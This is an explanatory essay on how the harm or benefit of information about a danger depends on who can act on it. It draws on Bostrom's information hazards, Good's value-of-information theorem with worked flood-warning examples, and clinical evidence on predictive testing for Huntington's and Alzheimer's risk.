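# How the harm done by dangerous information depends on who can act on it

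## What makes information about a danger hazardous?

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that true information, if it spreads, will cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. He left out false information because many of its harms are obvious. For example, people who wrongly believe that a carcinogenic drug is safe will keep taking it. Writers on the subject mostly have pathogens, weapons and computer systems in mind, but the definition also covers much smaller risks, such as those from information about a door lock.

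Suppose anyone can open a common make of front-door lock without a key by lifting the handle and turning it twice. A householder reads about the flaw, replaces her lock and is safer. A tenant across the road reads about it too, but his lease forbids him to touch the locks and his landlord doesn't answer letters, so the news only worries him. A burglar who reads about it can now get into every home on the street that still has the old lock, including the tenant's.

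The tenant and the householder read the same true sentence, but only the householder could act on it. The tenant could act by evening if the landlord wrote back to say yes, and the householder would be unable to act if she read the notice at an airport at the start of a month abroad.

This suggests that information about a danger tends to be more protective when defenders can do more, and that it is more hazardous for attackers to have it when they can do more. A holder is anyone who has the information or would have it after disclosure. Defenders are holders who would use it to prevent or reduce harm to themselves or others, and attackers are holders who would use it to cause harm.

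Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the degree of hazard depends partly on who might use the information. Only something like a state could make practical use of perfect knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in a banking program. A biological finding may be hazardous if a rogue state has it but harmless if a would-be bioterrorist has it and lacks the money or equipment to use it. The content of the information also matters, because even a capable actor can do little damage with some kinds of information.

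Müller (2006), in *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, thinks that the content of information can be enough to make spreading it wrong. He imagines that someone has found a way to kill all life on Earth at once. He argues that using it would be wrong for anyone, whatever their aim, so spreading the information is also wrong unless there is some further reason to do so. The only such reason he sees is a general principle that information should be free, which is the principle in dispute. But by "use" Müller means carrying out the method. A defender might want the same information in order to identify the method and block it, which would be a further reason to spread it. Where no one could block it, Müller's conclusion looks right, and the two-way claim supports the same conclusion because the information would help only the attacker.

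### Five of Bostrom's types

Bostrom lists about thirty kinds of information hazard, from military secrets to film spoilers. Only a few concern dangers of the door-lock kind.

A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can be as general as the thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. That thought may be all the guidance needed by what Bostrom calls "a suitably prepared developer", who can work out the details. Sometimes it is enough to learn that somebody else has succeeded. By specifying a prepared developer, Bostrom already accepts much of the view that the hazard depends on who has the information, since someone with no knowledge of physics and no laboratory could do little with the same idea.

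Attention hazards can arise from information that anyone could already look up. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, so anyone who points out an especially potent one shortens the search. If the flaw in the lock had been in a locksmiths' manual for years, a newspaper story about it would still be an attention hazard. Defenders can also create this hazard themselves. Bostrom observes that the better they focus their deliberations on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

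Bostrom sorts data, idea and attention hazards by the form in which the information travels, and other types by their effect. The second group includes enemy hazard, in which an adversary learns something and becomes a greater threat. His example is a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when it will be home. It also includes psychological reaction hazard, the risk that information will sadden, disappoint or otherwise distress the person who receives it.

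Whether information counts as a hazard also depends on whose point of view we take. If police learn where a criminal is hiding, they can harm him by arresting him. Bostrom does not class this as a risk, since the arrest may be a good thing, but he notes that it is one from the criminal's point of view. We also take a side when we call one party the "attacker" and the other the "defender".

Bostrom says he is cataloguing the ways information can do harm, not trying to establish how common or serious these harms are or how they compare with the benefits. Towards the end he remarks that the best response to a hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, and that the dangers of ignorance are often greater than those of knowledge. The catalogue is therefore not a case for keeping quiet, and it cannot settle whether the two-way claim is true, because he chose its examples to show harm. A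 list of cases in which a timely warning saved people might have been just as long.

A hazard is a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe, as the research group Convergence Analysis points out in an explainer on the term. There has to be some specific reason to expect harm, though. The group thinks it unhelpful to label all biological research an information hazard merely because something in it might one day prove dangerous.

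### What a holder needs in order to act

"What a holder can do" is too vague to test anything with. A holder's capacity to act has at least five parts, and in some everyday cases only one of them is missing.

- Means: a driver knows that her brakes have worn thin and cannot pay for new ones.
- Skill: a man on a beach sees that a current has caught a child, and he cannot swim.
- Time: a hail warning reaches a commuter two minutes before the hail, and his car is a mile away.
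- Authority: a trainee nurse notices that a prescription is for ten times the usual dose. She may not change it, and has to find someone who may.
- Motive: a passenger knows perfectly well what a seat belt does, has one beside him and leaves it hanging.

Philosophers writing about ability draw part of this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who has no racquet and is miles from any court. She has the general ability to serve, because she has learned how and has done it many times, but she lacks the specific ability, which requires every prerequisite for serving to be in place. Skill belongs with general ability. Means, time and authority help turn it into specific ability, which a person needs in order to protect a house or open a door.

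In ordinary English, motive is not part of ability. A locksmith who has no wish to rob anyone can open the faulty lock at least as easily as a burglar can. On one traditional analysis, a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried, whether or not they ever try. This report includes motive anyway because people don't act on dangerous information without one.

Psychologists who study behaviour include it for the same reason. *The behaviour change wheel* (Michie, van Stralen and West, 2011) offers a framework for designing ways to change behaviour, based on a model called COM-B, for capability, opportunity, motivation and behaviour. As *Ethical preparedness in health research and care* explains the model, a person, group or organisation must have the capability and the opportunity to do a thing, and must also want to do it more than they want to do something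 else. A burglar who learns about the lock may never use what he knows if the house next door has an open window. Unlike the five parts, COM-B counts knowledge as part of capability, along with skill. To ask how information affects people of differing capacity, one has to separate knowledge from the rest of capability and consider what happens when it is added.

Motive determines whether someone who holds the information is a defender or an attacker, while means, skill, time and authority mostly determine how large the effect will be. Those four also affect defenders and attackers unequally. A lack of authority holds back a tenant who respects his lease, but not a burglar, who was going to break the law anyway. (An attacker does need authority when access depends on it, as when an employee is given keys.) A flaw that only the owner may repair but anyone can exploit is therefore more dangerous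 than its technical description suggests.

Information can come in a form that supplies the skill needed to act on it. Müller discusses the security specialist Bruce Schneier's notion of "technique propagation", in which only a few specialists can perform a certain trick until someone packages it as a program that anyone can run without that skill. Similarly, a sentence saying that the lock has a flaw leaves most readers no more able to open it, while a short film about the same flaw, showing someone's hand on the handle, might enable every viewer to do so. An estimate of who can act therefore has to start from what people will be able to do once they have the information in the form disclosed.

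### Harm to the holder and harm to other people

The term "information hazard" covers both harm to the person who has the information, such as the tenant who loses sleep, and harm to other people, such as the burglar's victims who lose their silver. According to Convergence Analysis, some people use the term only for knowledge that hurts the person who has it, although the cases most worth worrying about are those in which other people get hurt.

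Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute divides information hazards into three kinds, according to Liu and Writer's script for a Rational Animations video. Direct hazards are inherently bad for the person who knows them, such as an internet post one wishes one had never read. State-of-mind hazards spoil a state of mind worth keeping, such as ignorance of how a novel ends. External hazards let someone do harm more generally, through malice or incompetence.

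The everyday case of harm to the holder is news of a distressing event that the reader can do nothing about. The two-way claim applies best to this case, because a reader with no means of responding is left with only the distress. The householder with the faulty lock may well have been just as frightened as the tenant for an hour or two, but she could also act on what she had learned. The claim does not cover spoilers, since they are not information about a danger, and being able to act on a novel's ending does not help anyone enjoy it.

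Liu and Writer use fentanyl as an example of an external hazard. In the 1990s someone anonymously published a simpler method of making the drug, and illegal laboratories used it to produce far more. The laboratories presumably already had equipment and customers but lacked an easy method. They wanted money rather than deaths, so "attacker" describes them only loosely, and careless or greedy people who have such information need watching as well as malicious ones.

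Withholding information about a danger can harm others too. Liu and Writer repeat Sandberg's example of the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet government knew of flaws in the reactor's design, but the plant's operators did not. Had they known, they might not have run the risky safety test that destroyed the plant. The information could have protected people because the operators controlled the reactor, though they would also have needed the freedom to call off the test.

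### What would count against the claim

The claim is about tendencies, so a single mishap, such as a householder botching the new lock and leaving the door ajar overnight, does not refute it. It would count against the claim if people who could change their locks and heard about the flaw fared worse on average than equally able people who heard nothing. One reason to think this could happen is what Bostrom calls commitment hazard, the risk that learning something will weaken a person's power to commit credibly to a course of action.

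Information is most hazardous when it reaches attackers who can use it but could not have discovered it themselves, so the hazard does not simply rise with an attacker's ability. Lewis and colleagues point out that highly sophisticated attackers probably know an easily discovered fact already or will soon find it, so defenders may gain from sharing it widely when such attackers are the main worry. When the attackers are numerous and unsophisticated, publicising even an easy discovery can be risky, because many of them would never have made it on their own. The quantity to watch is uplift, meaning how much more someone can do with the information than they could already do. A master burglar who has known about the lock for years gets no uplift from reading about it in the newspaper.

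The protective direction would also be weakened if information helped people who could do nothing with it. Bostrom describes a mother on her deathbed whose only son has died in a faraway war. If the letter with the news reaches her quickly, she will spend her last days in agony instead of dying in peace. But he notes that on some theories of well-being, a person's life goes worse if they are ignorant of important facts about its central concerns, however much the facts would hurt. If such a theory is right, the letter might be good for her although she can change nothing. One can fairly reply that the claim concerns protection, and the letter protects her from nothing. But that reply limits the claim to the harms that a danger brings, so the claim no longer covers everything that makes knowledge worth having.

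Bostrom mentions in passing that the mother might need to know so that she can alter her will. If so, she could act on the information after all, and the claim risks becoming empty. Once a warning has helped someone, it is nearly always possible to find an action that was open to them. The tenant could wedge a chair under the door handle, or take his valuables to his sister's. If he counts as able to act whenever such an option is found, no evidence could count against the claim. A fair test has to settle what the tenant can do, including options like these, before looking at how he fared.

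## When is advance knowledge of a danger worth having?

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a method that fixes what a person can do before asking how a warning would affect them. One first lists the person's options. One then works out how well they can expect to do by choosing from the list straight away, and how well by choosing from the same list after a signal, such as a test result, a forecast or a siren. The difference is the value of information:

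value of information = Σ P(s) × max EU(a given s) − max EU(a)

Here s is a signal that might arrive, P(s) is its probability, and Σ adds up the results for all possible signals. EU(a) is the expected utility of option a, which is the average of how good its possible outcomes would be for the person, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is. "Max" picks out the best option. In the first term the person can choose a different option for each signal, whereas in the second they must choose one option for all of them.

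### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page proof that this difference is never negative for a lone rational agent who gets the information free. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should learn more about a horse race before betting, if a probability based on little evidence is just as correct, relative to that evidence, as one based on a lot. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, also left a proof in a short note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

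The proof rests on the fact that anyone who receives a signal can ignore it. If they always did, they would do exactly as well on average as without it. Choosing the best option after each signal is at least as good in every case, and so at least as good on average. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set a different tax regime in each American state. By its own measure, it can't do worse than a government that must impose one regime on the whole country, because it could always pick the same regime everywhere.

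Advance knowledge is worth nothing when no signal would change the choice. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) gives the exact condition, which is that some option that was best beforehand is still best, or tied for best, after every signal that might arrive. A rain forecast is worth nothing to a man who has to walk to work and owns no umbrella, however much it changes his expectations. The tenant who may not touch his lock is in the same position if he has no other option.

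Good's result concerns expected value, so a true signal can still leave someone worse off. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) imagines a person who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to them. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they would stay in. If they learn only that it isn't raining, the average for going out rises to 10, so they go out. If it is windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have had indoors. It was still reasonable to find out, because before checking they had a two-thirds chance of switching to an option worth 10 on average and a one-third chance of keeping their 8. That averages about 9.3, compared with 8 if they hadn't checked.

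### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a woman keeps a shop beside a river. Each autumn, a flood has probability p = 0.1 and would cost her L = 100. She can hire a van and move her stock uphill at a cost c = 20, which prevents a fraction e of the loss. News that a flood is coming causes her distress d = 5, in the same units.

With no warning, hiring the van averts peL on average. Even at e = 0.9 that is only 9, less than the 20 she would pay, so she does best to leave the stock where it is. Now suppose a perfectly accurate warning reaches her before every flood and at no other time. Once she knows the flood is coming, the van is worth hiring if eL is greater than c. The warning is therefore worth

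p(eL − c − d) if eL is greater than c, and −pd otherwise.

At e = 0.9, the warning is worth 0.1 × (90 − 20 − 5), or +6.5. At e = 0.1, the van would save 10 and cost 20, so she doesn't hire it, and the warning is worth −0.5. Without the distress, the warning would be worth zero in the second case, as Good's theorem requires.

She is also worse off for having heard the news when e is between 0.2 and 0.25, even though hiring the van is then sensible. At e = 0.22, for example, the van saves her 2 more than it costs, which doesn't make up for a distress of 5. A warning is worth having only if the benefit of acting on it outweighs the distress it causes.

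Lead time, the time between a warning and the harm, affects the calculation through e. Suppose that each hour, for up to ten hours, the shopkeeper can move enough stock to avert another 9% of the loss, and that the van costs the same however long she keeps it.

| Hours of warning | Share of loss averted (e) | Does she hire the van? | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | Yes | +6.5 |
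| 5 | 0.45 | Yes | +2.0 |
| 3 | 0.27 | Yes | +0.2 |
| 2.5 | 0.225 | Yes | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.18 | No | −0.5 |

The shortest warning worth having is a little under two hours and fifty minutes. In a real case, the value of a warning may not rise steadily with its length. If she moved the most valuable stock first, a shorter warning would be enough. If the only road uphill closed an hour before the flood, a warning that came after the closure would be useless to her, however quickly she could load a van.

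False alarms change the sum in a different way. Suppose the warning still comes before every flood but also comes in a share f of the autumns without one, and each alarm, true or false, frightens her and makes her hire the van. At e = 0.9 its value is then

peL − (p + (1 − p)f)(c + d).

This comes to +4.25 if f is 0.1 and +2.0 if f is 0.2, and it falls below zero when f passes about 0.29. Once f passes about 0.39, she does better to ignore the alarm. At f = 0.5, for instance, a flood follows fewer than one alarm in five, so she leaves the stock alone, and the frights leave her 2.75 worse off on average. That is much worse than the −0.5 from an accurate warning of a flood she could do little about. Yet inaccuracy alone would not make the alarm harmful. If it didn't frighten her, it would be worth nothing at f = 0.5, since she could ignore it.

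The example also shows that a greater ability to act makes a warning more valuable only up to the point at which people would protect themselves anyway. Suppose the van costs 5 instead of 20, with e back at 0.9 and no false alarms. Since the van averts 9 on average, she hires it every autumn without waiting for a warning. A perfect warning would spare her the hire in nine autumns out of ten, saving 4.5 on average. After subtracting 0.5 for distress, the warning is worth 4.0 to her, compared with 6.5 when the van cost 20. If the van cost nothing, she would always use it, and a warning would only distress her. She is still better off overall with a cheaper van, even though the warning is worth less to her.

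### Assumptions that fail for real people

Good assumes that the information is free, and Ahmed and Salow take this to mean that getting it requires no time or lost opportunities, as well as no money. Information that takes attention to find therefore isn't free. Suppose the flood warning arrives among 200 bulletins a year, and reading each one takes time and effort worth 0.05 to the shopkeeper. Reading them all takes 10, but the warning is worth only 6.5, so she does better to read none of them. This doesn't refute the theorem, which covers only free information. But it does mean that publishing a warning doesn't ensure that people take it in, and that each extra bulletin makes the others a little less worth reading.

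Good also assumes that people revise their beliefs correctly and know how reliable a signal is. If the shopkeeper treated every alarm as true when f was 0.5, she would hire the van in 55 autumns out of 100. She would spend an average of 11 a year to save 9, so she would lose money even if the alarms never frightened her.

Ahmed and Salow give a stranger case, in which a person reasons correctly from a blurred observation. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a glance shows the hand's position only to within one either way. Someone offers two bets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the position is odd, the other if it is even. If the hand is at 53, the viewer can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the viewer bets on even and loses. Wherever the hand is, looking leads to the losing bet. Ahmed and Salow accept that the case depends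 on a disputed account of what a person learns from a blurred glance. It seems unlikely to matter much for a siren, which people either hear or don't.

A more serious difficulty is that people care about their beliefs as well as about what happens to them. The proof of Good's theorem assumes that an outcome is just as good or bad for someone who saw it coming as for someone who didn't. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Once the reader learns the villain's name, they would rather read the biography, but they would have been happier choosing without knowing it. Advance knowledge of a danger similarly spoils the time before the harm.

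*Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends expected utility theory to include the feelings people have about an outcome while it is still uncertain. It shows that these feelings can make preferences inconsistent over time. The shopkeeper might sign up for flood warnings in July but prefer not to open them in October, when the river is rising. In the model in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, anxiety can lead a patient to avoid the doctor even when information is easy to get, but never when the problem is small. If the model is right, the visits people avoid out of anxiety may be the ones that matter most.

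The example treats distress rather crudely, because it subtracts 5 when the shopkeeper gets bad news but adds nothing for her relief when no warning comes. Suppose instead that she worries all autumn in proportion to the odds, so that a one-in-ten chance of a flood causes her 0.5 units of worry. With a perfect warning system, she would have 5 units of worry in one autumn out of ten and none in the other nine, which also averages 0.5. On these assumptions the distress cancels out, and a warning she could do nothing about would be worth zero rather than −0.5. Anticipatory feelings make information harmful only if bad news adds more worry than good news takes away. That is plausible for someone who hardly thinks about a one-in-ten risk and much less so for someone who already lies awake over it, but how people actually feel after such news has to be measured.

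Anticipatory feelings also make it harder for anyone else to decide what a person should hear. In *The supply of information by a concerned expert* (2004), Caplin and Leahy ask how much a policy maker should tell a citizen whose beliefs affect their wellbeing. They show that economists cannot answer this with a standard utility function, which is inferred from people's choices. So a doctor who has seen a patient's choices may still not know whether the patient is better off hearing the news. Saying nothing does not avoid the problem, because patients respond to what they expect a doctor to tell them. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) treats doctors' everyday disclosure habits as an influence on patients' decisions, possibly a poor one, even when nobody designed them to have that effect.

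Finally, Good's guarantee assumes an agent acting alone. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that it can fail in games, because one person's actions can change how likely the possible states of the world are.

### Uses other than averting the harm

So far the shopkeeper has only had to decide whether to hire the van. With two hours' warning she can't usefully move her stock, but she might still ring her supplier to stop the next day's delivery and tell a customer to order a wedding cake elsewhere. If these calls are worth 8 to her when the flood comes, the warning is worth 0.1 × (8 − 5), or +0.3, even though she saves none of her stock. A warning can therefore be useful even when the harm is unavoidable, if the person warned can still act on it in other ways.

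The mathematics supports the reply. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) compares decision problems by how much information is worth in each. Leaving distress aside, free information is worth zero or more in every separate decision, so adding another decision cannot lower its total value. Adding an option to the same decision can lower it, as the cheap van did. A patient with an incurable illness may have several separate decisions to make, such as where to live, who will speak for her when she no longer can, and whether to refuse a treatment that would take up her last good months. A doctor who keeps the diagnosis from her because there is no cure has in effect made some of those choices for her.

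The formula doesn't fully account for consent. Suppose a patient would agree to an operation whatever the surgeon told her about the risk of a stroke. No signal would change her choice, so by the formula the information is worth nothing, or less than nothing if it frightens her. Most people would still say that the surgeon has to tell her, because agreeing to a risk is different from undergoing one. Some people also want to know the truth about their own lives for its own sake. Pettigrew describes a second theorem, due to Graham Oddie, that free evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs, whether or not they have a decision to make. But neither accuracy nor consent makes bad news less distressing, and a patient who says she would rather not know may be right that the news would do her more harm than good.

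A study that counts every patient with an incurable disease as unable to act will misclassify some of them, because the news could still have affected their plans and choices.

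## What happens to people warned of a danger they cannot escape?

Huntington's disease is one of the clearest examples in medicine of a danger that doctors can predict but nobody can prevent. This inherited disorder gradually takes away control of movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 60, and death follows about 20 years later. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene expansion that causes it. Since 1993, a blood test has shown people whether they have the expansion, often decades before any symptoms. No treatment slows the disease, and everyone with the expansion will develop it if they live long enough, apart from a few people whose expansions are unusually short.

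Carriers can still make some use of the result. *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease* (Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues, 2025) includes two first-person accounts. One is by a science graduate who tested positive, felt unsupported, and learned at a conference three months later that the clinic had given out-of-date information about when symptoms would start. The result has since motivated the graduate to travel and pursue other goals sooner. The other is by a 39-year-old man who put off the test until he and his partner wanted children. He tested positive, and they are now trying IVF with genetic testing of the embryos. He writes that he has probably thought more about his later years in the past few months than in his whole life before.

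### Choosing not to find out

Most people at risk of Huntington's disease never take the predictive test for it. *22 Years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016) counted 9,407 predictive tests in the UK between 1993 and 2014, and estimated that 17.4% of people at 50% risk had taken one. People most often took the test to reduce uncertainty. *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study*, which concerns testing for a bone disease, reports that many more people said they would take the Huntington's test before it existed than later did. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (2026) reports that those who decline worry about the effect on their children, fear a bad result or decide they would rather not know. Some clinicians interviewed for *Developing prognostic models that predict onset and progression rates* (2026) said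 that uncertainty can let people hope the disease will come late.

*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) draws on a study of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test when they enrolled. Over ten years about 7% took it, although the laboratory charged only $200 to $300. At regular visits, investigators examined the participants for signs of the disease without telling them the results, and asked them to estimate their own chance of carrying the gene. Among untested people with unmistakable signs, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying it.

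Untested people at 50% risk also behaved almost exactly like people who knew they didn't carry the gene. Participants who knew they carried it were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't, and more likely to divorce or make major changes to their finances. If people at 50% risk had planned according to their odds, they would have fallen somewhere in between. Even untested people whose symptoms put their risk above 90% mostly behaved as if they were healthy, though there was some sign that they retired earlier. The comparison is imperfect because people who choose to test may differ in other ways from people who don't. Oster and colleagues published a four-page corrigendum in 2016, which is worth checking before relying on an exact figure.

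To explain the pattern, Oster and colleagues propose a model in which people enjoy looking forward to good health. An untested person can believe that they don't have the gene, but must then make plans that fit the belief. A tested person makes the right plans and has to give up the belief if the result is bad. Suppose that a healthy life with the right plans is worth 1, and a life with the disease and the right plans is worth 0. Let p be the chance of carrying the gene, Ω the loss to a carrier who has planned for a healthy life, δ the weight the person gives to anticipation, and C the cost of the test. For someone who would otherwise live as if healthy,

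value of the test = p(Ω − δ) − C.

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.4 and a free test, if a carrier would lose 0.3 by planning wrongly, the test is worth −0.05 and the person does better not to take it. If the loss would be 0.6, perhaps because the person wants children and could use IVF, the test is worth +0.1. The more a person could do with the result, the more reason they have to get it, as the two-way claim predicts. When Ω is greater than δ, the test's value also rises with p, until the person would begin planning for illness anyway. This fits another finding, that people tended to seek the test after their symptoms worsened.

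The shopkeeper who worried about floods in exact proportion to the odds would gain as much relief from good news as she lost through bad news. In this model, an untested person hardly worries, so good news brings little relief, while bad news takes away a great deal of hope. But not everyone at risk is so hopeful. *Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington's disease* (2026) describes raised levels of depression and anxiety in people who are uncertain about their genetic status. And a person's decision to avoid a test shows only how they expect to feel afterwards, and that expectation may be wrong.

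### After a bad result

When testing for Huntington's disease began, doctors feared that bad results would lead to suicides. *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide* (Almqvist et al., 1999) surveyed testing centres, which reported on 4,527 people. After getting their results, 5 people killed themselves, 21 attempted suicide and 18 entered hospital for psychiatric reasons, a total of 0.97% of those tested.

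Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many of the 44 would have come to harm anyway. All five people who died already had signs of Huntington's, which affects mood. But 13 people without symptoms had a crisis in the first year after testing, and 11 of them had tested positive, whereas about 45% of UK results for people at 50% risk are positive. The numbers are small, but they suggest that positive results contributed to some crises. A recent psychiatric history and unemployment also raised the risk.

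People who take the Huntington's test normally see a genetic counsellor first, and support afterwards also seems to matter. *Genetic testing for monogenic forms of motor neuron disease/amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2024) notes that a positive result followed by a lack of support can contribute to serious mental illness, including suicide attempts, but that research on testing for motor neuron disease is scarce. Unwelcome genetic news can therefore cause severe harm, but this appears to be uncommon among people who asked for the news and had help with it.

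### A randomised trial of unwelcome news

A better way to test whether the news itself causes distress is to give it to some people at random and withhold it from others. *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of the REVEAL trial, which did this. One version of the APOE gene, ε4, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease without making it certain. When the trial ran, from 2000 to 2003, knowing they had ε4 gave carriers no medical benefit.

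The researchers recruited healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's. They told all of them about the risk that comes with a family history, and also gave 111 of them, but not the other 51, their APOE result. Over the following year the two groups had similar average scores for anxiety, depression and distress about the test. Anxiety averaged 4.5 on a 63-point scale among those who learned their result and 4.4 among those who didn't. Depression averaged 8.8 and 8.7 on a 60-point scale. Distress about the test averaged 6.9 and 7.5 on a 75-point scale, on which scores of 20 to 40 may indicate a serious problem.

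Those averages mix people who got good news with people who got bad news, so the results for people who learned that they had ε4 matter more here. Their distress about the test over the year was 1.4 points higher than in the group told nothing about their genes, with a plausible range from 1.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher. The researchers had taken 5 points as the smallest difference that would matter clinically. Among people who learned that they did not have ε4, distress was 2.5 points lower than in the group told nothing. Neither difference was statistically clear, but there is no sign that bad news raised distress more than good news lowered it.

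Withholding results also had drawbacks. Some participants were unhappy at not getting their result, and 16% of those who weren't told dropped out, compared with 5% of those who were.

REVEAL can't show how the news would affect someone who didn't want it. Of 301 people who took part in a first telephone interview, only 162 were randomised. The researchers screened out people with high anxiety or depression scores, and everyone who took part had counselling. Green and colleagues also say that detecting rare or delayed harms would take larger and longer studies. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers* (2016) describes an earlier, smaller study in which 8 of 27 people who learned that they had ε4 said they felt depressed a month later, and 4 of 27 did after ten months. None of those without ε4 said so at any point.

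A later REVEAL trial comes closer to testing this claim than the evidence above. ε4 is also associated with coronary artery disease, which people can do a good deal to prevent. The researchers told some participants only about their risk of Alzheimer's and told others about their risk of both diseases. MDedge's *Disclosing both heart, Alzheimer's risks during APOE testing found safe* reports that people told about both were less distressed and reported more changes in their health behaviour. Carriers in that group had received more bad news, but it was about a danger they could act on. The changes in behaviour were self-reported, so the actual changes may be smaller.

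### When the same result becomes more useful

Alzheimer's is now a partial test of what happens when people can do something about a danger that was once inescapable. Since 2023 regulators have approved drugs, including lecanemab, that clear a protein called amyloid from the brain and modestly slow decline in people who already have mild symptoms. The drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, and people with the ε4 variant of the APOE gene face a higher risk of both. *CONNECT 4 APOE* (Bradbury, Egleston and colleagues, 2025) notes that APOE testing has therefore become common for patients considering the drugs. The result can now help a patient decide whether to accept treatment, whereas in 2003 it gave her only a risk estimate.

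Her healthy daughter has gained much less. Even *Now is the time* (2026), which argues for wider APOE testing, accepts that having ε4 doesn't yet change the medical care of someone without symptoms. Brain scans and, more recently, blood tests can also detect amyloid in healthy people. *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure and Short-Term Psychological Distress* (Grill, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two rival sets of diagnostic criteria. One classifies a healthy person with amyloid as already having Alzheimer's, and the other as only at risk. Both sets advise doctors not to give healthy people these results until trials show that treatment delays impairment.

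Grill and colleagues studied 3,414 healthy volunteers who learned their amyloid and APOE results while applying for trials of lecanemab. One to three days later, distress on the 75-point scale averaged 6.5 in people with no detectable amyloid, 8.8 in those with an intermediate level and 10.5 in those with a high level. It was highest, at 14.1, in people who had both a high level and two copies of ε4. Worse news caused more distress, but the averages stayed below the range that would worry a clinician. These volunteers could also act on a bad result, since a raised amyloid level made them eligible for a trial.

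Evidence on blood tests is thinner. In *No cognitive or psychological impact from returning research Alzheimer disease biomarkers*, Hartz, Jackson and colleagues (2026) offered healthy people aged 65 or over an estimate of their five-year risk, based on APOE and either a blood test for amyloid or brain scans. They randomly assigned 70 people to receive their results within weeks and 66 to wait a year. Among people with raised amyloid, depression scores changed by 0.7 points more in those who heard promptly, far short of the 4 points that counts as a clinical decline. The paper is a preprint, and fewer than half of the 341 people recruited received results after randomisation. *Dementia risk factors and biomarkers in subjective cognitive decline* (2026) studied patients at an Italian clinic for people worried about their memory. It found distress well below the clinical threshold after they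 learned the result of a blood test for p-tau217, a protein linked to Alzheimer's. The sample was small, and the patients learned several other risk results at the same time.

Warnings may do harm besides lowering mood. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* (2022) describes research in which people who learned their APOE result became less confident in their memory and did worse on memory tests. Hartz and colleagues also looked for a decline in thinking and found none. People may also give up trying to protect themselves. Among the 199 healthy adults in *Emotional response to amyloid beta status disclosure among research participants* (2025), motivation to change lifestyle had fallen slightly six months after a bad amyloid result, but it also fell after a good one, so despair can't be the whole explanation.

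Being able to act on bad news doesn't always make it easier to bear. *Emotional distress following amyloid PET result disclosure* (2025) reports greater distress in people with cognitive symptoms than in people without them, even though those with symptoms are the ones who can have the drugs. They are nearer to the harm, and a drug that slows decline a little doesn't remove much of the threat. For them, the case for disclosure rests on the decisions they can now make, which may be well worth some extra distress.

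Years after getting their amyloid results, the healthy volunteers in *Long-Term Recall of Amyloid PET Results* (2025) showed little lasting distress and little change in behaviour, and some no longer remembered the result correctly. Once the distress has faded, news of this kind seems to have almost no value for many healthy people, which is consistent with Good's theorem that information has zero value if it changes no decision.

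### Which results should doctors return?

Laboratories that read a patient's whole genome to explain one illness may find signs of another. Geneticists decide which of these incidental findings to report partly by whether they are "actionable", meaning that treatment or monitoring could prevent or greatly reduce the harm. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics listed 56 genes that laboratories should check whenever they sequence a patient's genome, and the list has since grown to more than 80. It includes BRCA1, because a woman with a harmful variant can have more frequent scans or preventive surgery. The Huntington's gene and APOE are not on the list.

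Actionability in this sense is narrower than capacity to act. It covers only medical measures, which leaves out retiring early, choosing IVF or buying insurance for long-term care. It also depends on the disease and not on the person's circumstances, so a BRCA1 result counts as actionable even for a woman who can't afford the scans.

The College at first told laboratories to report these findings whether or not the patient wanted them. It reasoned that a doctor who knows of a preventable danger has a duty to warn. Critics replied that patients have a right not to know, and in 2014 the College agreed that patients could opt out. International agreements already recognised such a right. UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights (1997) says that everyone's decision about whether to learn the results of a genetic examination should be respected.

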